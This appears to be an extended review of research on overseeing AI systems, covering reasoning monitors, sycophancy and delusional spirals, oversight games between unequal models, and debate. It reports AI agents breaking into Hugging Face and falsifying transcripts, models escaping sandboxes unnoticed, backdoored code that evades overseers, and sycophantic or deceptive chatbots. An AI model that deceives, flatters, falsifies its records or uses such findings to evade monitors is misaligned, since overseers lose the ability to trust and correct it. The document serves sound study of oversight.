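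AISI judges that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models working as agents with long chains of thought. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the detector did little better than chance on the errors, which fits that assessment. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan, although the company is investing more in a combination of other methods.

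Henry also describes the investigation that followed when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and the 91-page report doesn't contain the word "interpretability". METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small passages that the agents had successfully falsified. Yet OpenAI concluded that its current reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

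AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own, and expects that monitors relying only on actions or written reasoning may reliably catch less misbehaviour in future.

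## Long conversations between one user and one model

In the experiments so far, an overseer reads an answer, judges it and moves on. Someone who talks to the same chatbot for weeks also oversees it, but the chatbot's earlier replies have helped form the beliefs that person uses to judge it.

Suppose a programmer writes, "I think startswith() is enough to keep users inside /safedir." The chatbot agrees and adds that many developers use this check. The programmer treats that as a second opinion, so the next message begins "Since startswith() is secure" and asks how to use it for an upload folder. The chatbot now has a more confident statement to agree with. After ten such exchanges, the programmer may be certain of something they only suspected at the start, even though nobody has tested it.

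The chatbot usually learns nothing during the conversation. Its tendency to agree, known as sycophancy, comes from earlier training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

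But rewards for agreement can't be the whole explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% as much sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a later stage that used verifiable rewards, which is hard to attribute to people's preference for agreement.

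*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that every base model it tested tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model with further training. This second tendency matters more in a long conversation, because even a chatbot that starts by disagreeing may soon give in.

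### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to show that a perfectly logical user can get caught in this loop, not just careless or vulnerable people.

The user starts 50% sure of a false belief, such as that the startswith() check is secure. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random according to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that the check is secure, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if that claim is invented. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

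An impartial chatbot says the check is secure 60% of the time when it is secure and 40% of the time when it is not. Each such reply therefore multiplies the user's odds that the check is secure by 1.5, and each reply that it is not secure divides them by 1.5.

| Replies for the false belief, minus replies against | Her confidence in it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 12 | 99% |

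With an impartial chatbot, only 40% of replies support the false belief, so the user usually drifts towards the truth. A chatbot that always flatters her supports the false belief whenever she states it. Once she is more than 50% sure of that belief, she states it more often than not, and the conversation tends to make her more sure.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. It happened less often with a chatbot that invented claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion, than with a sycophantic one, so agreeing with the user does harm beyond the harm done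 by false claims.

They then tested two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from inventing anything, so it could flatter her only by choosing between the two true facts. When she states the false belief, at least one of the facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she states the truth, the chatbot has to report a fact against it only if both facts point the wrong way, which happens 16% of the time. At these rates, the conversation tends to strengthen the false belief only once she is more than 71% sure of it. Spirals became less common in the simulations but did not disappear.

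The second remedy was to warn the user. She then knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to work out how often its replies were sycophantic. The warning helped a lot, and very sycophantic chatbots became less dangerous than moderately sycophantic ones because she could spot them. But spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Some risk remained even with both remedies, partly because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention.

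The model leaves out other sources of evidence. If the original, unwarned user also sees one randomly chosen fact from elsewhere in each round, the point at which the conversation starts to strengthen the false belief rises from 50% to 60% with the chatbot that invents claims, and from 71% to 92% with the one that doesn't. A weak outside source helps much more if the chatbot is also truthful. A decisive test works with either chatbot, so opening a file in /safedir-private would settle the programmer's question no matter how many times the chatbot had agreed.

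The model also treats each reply as new evidence, whereas a careful person who hears the same reason ten times should count it once. It has no term for the generator's size, so it predicts more spirals with scale only if larger models flatter users more.

### From echo to amplification

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, argue that repeated conversations can make people more confident without giving them any new information. They draw on work by Glickman and Sharot on how people and AI systems influence each other, and suggest that users are probably unaware of the change. They present a framework rather than an experiment, and don't say when such a loop would increase a bias or correct it.

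A simple formula helps here. Let b be the user's bias, meaning how far their estimate is from the truth. The system's answer has a bias of g × b, and the user moves a share w of the way towards it. Then

new bias = b × (1 + w(g − 1))

Suppose w is 0.2. If the system exaggerates the user's bias by half (g = 1.5), the bias grows by 10% per exchange and is 2.6 times as large after ten. If the system is accurate (g = 0), the bias shrinks by 20% per exchange, and about a tenth of it remains after ten. If the system only repeats the user's view (g = 1), the bias stays the same, but the user in Chandra and colleagues' analysis becomes more biased even in this case because she counts each repetition as independent evidence.

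Chat logs of people who became delusional show the user and the chatbot influencing each other. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, many of whom they found through a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. A separate AI model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot only responded to the user.

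| Influence of a delusional message | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. If that is right, starting a new conversation might help, as long as the chatbot doesn't carry over a memory of the old one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages.

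These logs can't show how common spirals are, because the people in them had already been through one. They also don't prove causation, since something outside the conversation could have affected both the user and the model. Most participants whose model was known used GPT-4o, so the study can't compare larger and smaller models.

An experiment with ordinary users suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or forecasting a share price. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making their decision, they then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one prompted to be more sycophantic, or had no chat.

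The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected them to move further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't push them apart compared with having no chat.

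Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the advice and made allowances for the flattery. That fits their finding that less frequent AI users converged less. The result doesn't rule out rare spirals, because it is an average over short conversations about unfamiliar tasks. Mehta and colleagues' participants had each exchanged about 20,000 messages with their chatbots on subjects that mattered to them.

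### Whether larger models flatter more

Early measurements suggested that sycophancy increased with model size. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same in Google's PaLM models on questions of opinion, and noted that there was no obvious reason why size should have this effect. It also found that training the models to follow instructions made them more sycophantic.

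Small models have since caught up. On the same kind of opinion questions, Yang and colleagues' finished models, the smallest of which had only 3 billion parameters, agreed with the user 92% to 94% of the time. A larger model could score only slightly higher.

Larger models now usually resist user pressure better on questions with a correct answer. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models took longer to give in and changed their position less often. Reasoning models also resisted better. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, tested two model families on medical exam questions. When a model had answered correctly, they asked the question again with a wrong answer suggested by the user. They then measured how often the model switched to that answer, minus an estimate of random switching.

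| Model | Plain suggestion | User claims to be a medical expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Size helped Qwen resist a plain suggestion once the model reached 14 billion parameters, but size helped much less when the user claimed expertise. The smallest Llama model switched so erratically in the expert condition that the correction removed its whole score. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave in to supposed experts about twice as often as the 3-billion-parameter one. In a real conversation, users may also sound more like experts as they grow more confident, which would make a model with this weakness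 easier to sway over time.

A weak model can also appear independent because it can't follow the user's suggestion. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 accepted a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 accepted none. But on easier problems, GPT-3.5 accepted wrong hints 24% to 32% of the time. The paper's explanation is that accepting a wrong answer takes some ability to construct plausible reasoning for it.

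Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other released models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. They also found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyed it less. If users generally react that way, training on their approval won't always push a model towards more flattery.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also scored better than any other Claude model tested on MASK, Anthropic's measure of sycophantic dishonesty, although the company's Opus and Mythos models are more capable. The improvement came with a slight increase in needlessly discouraging or dismissive responses.

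The later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a more capable model that is "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. The pressure comes mainly from system prompts (instructions from whoever deploys the model) that ask it to assert something false, so the finding doesn't measure flattery. But it is another reason not to assume that honesty improves automatically with capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that trends with scale depend on the setting, and that differences in model family, preference data and test design may explain some of them.

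Less flattery also changes what agreement is worth to the user. By Bayes' rule, agreement should multiply the odds that the user is right by

P(agrees, if the user is right) / P(agrees, if the user is wrong)

Suppose an older chatbot agrees with 95% of correct beliefs and 60% of wrong ones. If it agrees with a user who was 50% sure, the user's confidence should rise to 61%. If a newer chatbot still agrees with 95% of correct beliefs but only 10% of wrong ones, the user's confidence should rise to 90%. The newer chatbot endorses wrong beliefs far less often, but each endorsement does more to convince the user. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI verifiers.

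### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A chatbot can also change a user's mind by arguing for a fixed position, as one-sided advisers do in some judging experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether disclosure protects people from this. 1,500 UK adults each had a conversation of two to six turns with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to use facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues had found these instructions to be the most persuasive in a 2025 study.

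| What participants learned | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| They were talking to an AI | 13.1 |
| They were talking to an AI, plus its aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably had no effect because at least 98% of participants in every group, with or without the label, knew they had been talking to a chatbot. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. People who saw it argued back more and considered the conversation more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without any disclosure, so their smaller shift wasn't caused by ending the conversation early.

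In this case, more transparency about the generator made a two-party loop safer without an outside check on the chatbot's claims. As in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, though, knowing about the chatbot's strategy reduced its influence without removing it. The effect may also fade as people get used to such notices, and it depends on the deployer telling the truth. Sycophancy may be harder to disclose, since the developer might never have instructed the chatbot to flatter anyone.

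Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same model throughout, so their result doesn't show how capacity or further training affects persuasion. They also chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so the average shift on other subjects could be smaller.

### What the chatbot replaces

A chatbot can affect a user's beliefs without harming the user. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that whether it does harm depends on what the user would otherwise have done. He cites a study in *Science* that found chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Those people were mostly strangers on Reddit or advice columnists, who have little reason to spare anyone's feelings. A spouse or close friend might flatter the user as much as a chatbot does, or more.

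Tappin makes a similar point about information. In some experiments, people who consulted ChatGPT ended up with beliefs that were more accurate than those of people who looked nothing up, and about as accurate as those of people who searched the web. Comparisons with expert-written material gave mixed results. Conlon and Schwardmann's no-chat group is a useful baseline for how people decide alone, but it doesn't show what happens when they ask someone they know.

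The objection applies to claims about overall harm, but it doesn't make a flattering chatbot a better source of evidence. A programmer is worse off if the chatbot replaces a colleague's review of the path function. If the programmer would otherwise have shipped the function without asking anyone, even a sycophantic chatbot might help by mentioning symbolic links.

The alternatives can also change as more people use chatbots. Tappin notes that the friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to their own chatbot. Even if the friend answers, they may have asked the same model, in which case the user mistakes a repeated opinion for a second, independent one.

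## Measuring oversight as a contest between unequal models

The generators in Zhou and colleagues' study were trying to answer correctly, and their errors were ordinary mistakes. An overseer may also face a generator that is trying to get a bad output accepted. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) turns that situation into four games between a generator and an overseer that tries to stop it. About fifteen language models played both roles against one another, so the results show how success depends on the ability of each side. The scaling here is in general ability, and therefore in the capability gap, rather than in capacity, since a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 ranks slightly above a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 on the paper's ability scale.

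### Ratings for each role

The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number such that the difference between two players' numbers predicts who will win. Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the generator Houdini, and each model has a separate rating for each role: E_G as Guard and E_H as Houdini. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

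An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 76% when it is 200 points ahead, and 9% when it is 400 points behind. Reward models use the same curve to predict people's preferences, with one point of reward corresponding to about 174 Elo points. Engels and colleagues found the ratings that best fitted the win rates between all pairs of models.

They then compared each model's ratings in a game with its general ability, for which they used its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They expected the link to have three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play the game properly and its rating stays low. Above a higher level g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can. Between the two, its rating rises in a straight line:

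rating = L, if g is below g₁

rating = L + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂

rating = L + α(g₂ − g₁), if g is above g₂

L is the lower plateau and α is the slope. To check this shape, they had models write programs to play Counting-to-21, in which two players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Programs from the weakest models often broke the rules, those from the strongest played perfectly, and those from models in between improved roughly linearly.

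The slopes determine whether oversight gets harder. Suppose an overseer and a generator are evenly matched, and the generator gains 200 points of general ability. If its slope is 0.5, it gains 100 points in the game, and the same overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%. If the overseer also gains 200 points of general ability and has a slope of 1, its chance rises to 64%. Only the generator's slope matters when the overseer is a human reviewer, whose general ability stays fixed, but both slopes matter when it is an AI that the developer keeps upgrading.

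### The four games

| Game | What the overseer does | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Generator's rating as ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Finds a hidden killer among the players | Rises | Rises more slowly |
| Debate | Chooses between two argued answers | Rises | Stays about level |
| Backdoor Code | Flags sabotaged programs | Almost level | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Plans how to contain an AI | Rises | Barely changes |

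In Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and five are villagers. The Mafia player eliminates a villager each night. Each day, the survivors discuss who the Mafia player might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, who wins if only one villager is left. Models with greater general ability played both roles better, but detection improved faster. Engels and colleagues tested only this arrangement and warn that the rates of improvement could change with two Mafia players who could work together.

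In the Debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds before a judge that could not see the source text. The questions came from four datasets, 20 from each. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, more capable judges were more accurate, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that pattern is reliable, a judge of fixed ability should do no worse as the debaters improve. Two of the other datasets gave similar results, though one was noisy. On the fourth, BoolQ, more capable models were not much better in either role.

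In Backdoor Code, the generator alters a correct program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output for at least one input. The overseer reads the altered program five times, and the majority verdict decides whether to flag it. This is the worrying case because stronger generators won more often, while stronger overseers were only slightly better at stopping them.

But a given overseer was about as likely to miss a working backdoor whichever model had written it. Stronger generators won more because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. If a generator successfully sabotages 30% of programs and the overseer misses half of those, for example, the generator wins 15% of the time. A better generator that sabotages 60% would win 30% of the time at the same miss rate.

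Zhou and colleagues did find higher miss rates for stronger generators' mistakes. One possible explanation for the difference is that the tests in Backdoor Code rule out most kinds of flaw, leaving a stronger model little room to be subtler. Engels and colleagues say most of the successful backdoors would be obvious to a human reviewer. The rules also don't penalize false alarms, so an overseer that flagged every program would never lose. This may partly explain why weak overseers did almost as well as strong ones. In Mafia, by contrast, the villagers lose one of their own if they accuse the wrong player.

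In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays the system that monitors it. Each submits five actions per month for five simulated months. A third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides at the end whether the AI has escaped. Greater capability helped the monitor but hardly helped the escaping AI. Engels and colleagues suggest this is because all the models came up with similar kinds of plans.

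The narrator may also have made the differences between models look smaller. It can't reward a plan it doesn't understand, and it tends to reuse its own plots. A scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, whom the AI usually tries to manipulate, appears in about 12% of the transcripts. Describing an escape is also much easier than carrying one out. When AISI had models try to leave simulated sandboxes, the newest ones escaped unnoticed more often than earlier ones.

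### Do other contests show the same slopes?

The Mafia result has had the most follow-up, and the first comparison seems to contradict it. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a video game in which five crewmates carry out tasks while two impostors secretly kill them, and players meet to vote someone out. In 2,054 games among 18 models, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher ratings than other models as impostors but not as crewmates, so progress at the frontier seemed to improve deception but not detection.

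These ratings count wins, however, and an impostor can win without deceiving anyone, for example by surviving until time runs out. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) separated deception from winning by recording the players' beliefs at fixed points during meetings. In more than 8,700 games among 21 models, a crewmate's rating correlated strongly with its skill at detection (0.81), but an impostor's rating correlated only weakly with its skill at deception (0.22). Among the open models, detection improved with the number of parameters, but deception did not. This supports Engels and colleagues' result for Mafia and is evidence about capacity, although the models also differed in family and training.

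Earlier experiments reviewed in *WOLF* (2025) found that models lied convincingly but were poor at detecting lies. This is compatible with a steeper slope for detection than for deception, since a skill can start low and improve quickly.

Individual models can be far from the trend. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) ran 14,000 games of a four-player version of Mafia, in which a detective knows who the killer is and has to convince a villager. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. In one game, it wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective and then voted against her. Larger models had no consistent advantage in any role, so a developer can't judge a particular overseer by its general ability alone.

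The link with general ability also depends on the kind of game. In *SocialGym* (2026), games with hidden roles ranked the models in the same order as the whole benchmark. But in simple games where players choose their moves from a table of pay-offs, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came second and the 12-billion-parameter version came last.

### Crossing a wide gap in small steps

If an overseer is much weaker than the model it has to check, a developer can put other models in between. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, because a model that deceived its overseer would then be trusted to check a stronger model.

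Let A be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final generator, and B the gap between their ratings in the game. If both roles have a slope of 1 and the developer divides the gap into n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

(1 + 10^((B − A + A/n)/400))^(−n)

B − A is the generator's advantage over an equally capable overseer. Each step adds A/n to it, because the generator is more capable than its overseer by that amount. Multiplying the steps' chances, as the formula does, assumes that one overseer's failure doesn't make the next one's more likely.

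In one of Engels and colleagues' examples, A is 500 and B is 300. An overseer would be 200 points ahead of an equally capable generator, so this game favours overseers. The formula gives:

| Steps | Generator's lead in each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
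| 10 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Splitting the gap in two makes each check enough easier to outweigh having to pass two of them. Adding a third step lowers the overall chance of success, because each of the three checks succeeds only 54.8% of the time and would need to succeed 56.8% of the time to match the two-step chain. However small the steps become, no check can succeed more than 76% of the time, the overseer's success rate against an equally capable generator. The chain's overall chance of success is the product of these rates, so it approaches zero as the chain gets longer.

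Longer chains work only in games that strongly favour overseers. When the generator has almost no chance against an equally capable overseer, the best number of steps for a gap of A points is close to A × ln(10)/400, or about nine for a gap of 1,500 points. When the generator has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best. The best number also depends on how much each side gains from general ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gain more than generators do, so the later checks are easier and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but one step is best for larger gaps because the generator gains more from ability. A chain with unequal steps might do better than any of these, but Engels and colleagues didn't test one.

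The NeurIPS version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calculates the success rate of the best chain in each game when the final generator is 400 points above the first overseer. The rates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point lead means that voters prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. In the researchers' forum summary, which has the same title, success falls to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points.

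### How far to trust the projections

These rates are projections. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so any two were less than 300 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond that range and assumed that performance would not plateau in either role. They also tested only single checks, not a chain in which one model's verdict affected the next.

A judge who tossed a coin in Debate would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. Debate looks much safer than the other games partly because it has only two possible answers. Villagers who voted at random would win roughly 40% of Mafia games, yet the projection gives them 13.5%. A very persuasive Mafia player might talk them into doing worse than chance, but an overseer that kept losing this way could ignore the discussion and vote at random. The projection doesn't allow for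 that because it is a straight line that falls indefinitely.

Costa and Vicente's formula does. In their version of the game, the log-odds that the Mafia player wins are

v × (m − d)

where m is the Mafia player's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. A villager who ignores both of them has a v of zero, so the Mafia player wins half the time, however skilled it is. The formula also implies that a more responsive overseer can do worse. If m is greater than d, raising v helps the Mafia player. Costa and Vicente found that the formula predicted win rates fairly well for combinations of models they had left out when fitting it, although it was least accurate where the Mafia player was very likely to win.

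Chatbot Arena scores are also an imperfect measure of ability, because people vote for the answers they prefer. A developer can raise a model's score by training it to win approval without making it more able. Engels and colleagues think this may explain some of the outliers in Counting-to-21. Random errors in a measure of ability usually make fitted slopes look flatter than they are. Since each model has the same Arena score in both roles, the finding that one slope is steeper than the other is probably more reliable than a success rate for a particular gap.

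The generators were also instructed to deceive rather than trained to. Engels and colleagues note that training might make a model better at deception, but they couldn't test this because outsiders can't retrain many of the models they used. Training may help less than expected, though. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that rewarding models for winning did not reliably make them better across such games. The gains were largest in games that gave more structured feedback on how to play.

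All the models are old by late-2026 standards, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o. Since then, skills that were improving linearly may have levelled off and flat ones may have begun to rise. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, one of the four researchers, put the probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. The failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are also about 90%, but games between models of this age can't support such a forecast. The paper leaves open whether scalable oversight will work in practice.

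### Overseers that need not stay behind

Oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap between generator and overseer widens, but a developer could keep the gap from widening by upgrading an AI overseer along with the generator. If the gap stays constant as both improve, the fitted slopes predict that oversight becomes more reliable in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and less reliable in Backdoor Code. Finding an overseer the developer can trust is harder, because the most capable one available may be a copy of the generator. A developer that doesn't trust the generator has little reason to trust its copy.

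Sometimes an overseer needs better instructions more than greater ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that nine models acting as monitors fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy. The shortfall had no clear relationship with capability, although a sample of nine models could reveal only a strong one. A 20-line program could do the task perfectly. When the researchers told the models what to compare, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8% among the seven models tested both with and without that instruction.

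An overseer that receives a correct warning still has to know how to act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one model tried to sell a used car to another while hiding a transmission fault that would cost about $6,000 to repair. A small third model read the seller's private reasoning and alerted the buyer when it detected concealment. Buyers walked away more often after these alerts, but weaker buyers often failed to turn the warning into a fair counter-offer and still accepted a bad deal.

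## Adding a second model that argues or criticises

In debate, a rival model argues against the generator's answer and the overseer compares the two cases, which gives the overseer more information than a warning would. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Most experiments since then have skipped debate training and instead prompted already trained models to argue, measuring how often a weaker judge picks the right answer.

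### One story, two arrangements

Suppose a captain in a science-fiction story turns her ship around. A judge has to decide, without reading the story, whether she did it to rescue a stranded crew or to hide stolen cargo.

In consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer a single model, the consultant, will argue for. If the coin assigns it the cargo answer, the consultant, which has read the story, quotes a line in which the captain clears out the hold without telling anyone why. Software confirms that the quotation is genuine. When the judge asks what the captain put in the hold, the consultant replies with another carefully chosen line. It never mentions that the rescued crew are asleep in the hold two pages later. After a few exchanges, the judge picks an answer.

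In debate, a second model that has read the story argues for the rescue. Each model writes an opening argument without seeing the other's, and they then respond to each other in later rounds. The second model can quote the passage about the sleeping crew, and the judge must then decide which reading fits both quotations.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment with people in every role, including members of New York University's debate team. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and a round of argument could reveal at most 1.8% of a typical story. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. When GPT-4 did the arguing, there was no difference between debate and consultancy.

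The judges' mistakes suggest why the arguers' skill might matter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had missed an argument or quotation it could have used, and better debaters would probably miss fewer. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which better consultants would probably do more often.

### More persuasive models

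*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with language models as the arguers. The judges were either language models or people, and the questions were again about stories the judges could not see.

| Set-up | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
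| Debate | 76% | 88% |

For comparison, an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

They then built 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness from four language models. Some wrote up to 16 or 32 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. That other model had not read the story, so it could not just pick the most truthful version. The debaters met in a tournament, and each received one Elo rating for arguing for the right answer and another for arguing for the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive models.

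With consultants, selecting for persuasive arguments had the opposite effect and made the judge less accurate. It helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that these models already argued well for right answers, so their arguments for wrong ones had more room to improve.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Let w₁ be how often the judge believes a consultant who is right, and w₂ how often the judge believes one who is wrong, which is the miss rate. Each case comes up half the time, so

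accuracy = (w₁ + 1 − w₂) / 2

If W is the consultant's overall success rate, the average of w₁ and w₂, then

accuracy ≤ 1.5 − W

because w₁ cannot exceed 100%. A consultant that convinces the judge 70% of the time leaves room for 80% accuracy at most, and one that succeeds 90% of the time leaves room for only 60%. Persuasiveness must eventually hurt the judge here. Debate between two copies of a model has no such limit, since each copy wins half the time however skilled they both are. Accuracy depends on the right side's lead over the wrong side. On the Elo curve, a lead of 100 points gives 64% accuracy. Nothing guarantees that this lead will grow with skill, so the tournament was a real test.

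The tournament scaled both general capability, by varying the language model, and optimisation pressure, by choosing among 16 arguments. The choice of model made the most difference. Choosing among 16 arguments adds only about 1.8 nats of optimisation pressure by the best-of-n formula, far less than training adds. The judges were also AI models. The nearest evidence about human judges comes from Michael and colleagues, who found signs that debate worked better with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4, and that consultancy worked worse with skilled human consultants.

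The quotation checker also made judges more accurate. Without it, the side defending the wrong answer could make up its own version of the story. Judges were most accurate when debaters could submit quotations but no arguments. The rival model may therefore have helped mainly by finding the right passage, while simple software confirmed that the passage was real.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

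A judge with all the relevant information may still be unable to solve the problem. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the set-ups on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing in the main experiments, and the judges were equally strong or weaker models.

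Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge could see all the material, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without one. Stronger debaters slightly improved accuracy on tasks with an article the judge could not read, and the trend was weaker on the other tasks. This roughly fits the flat slope for debaters in Engels and colleagues' Debate game.

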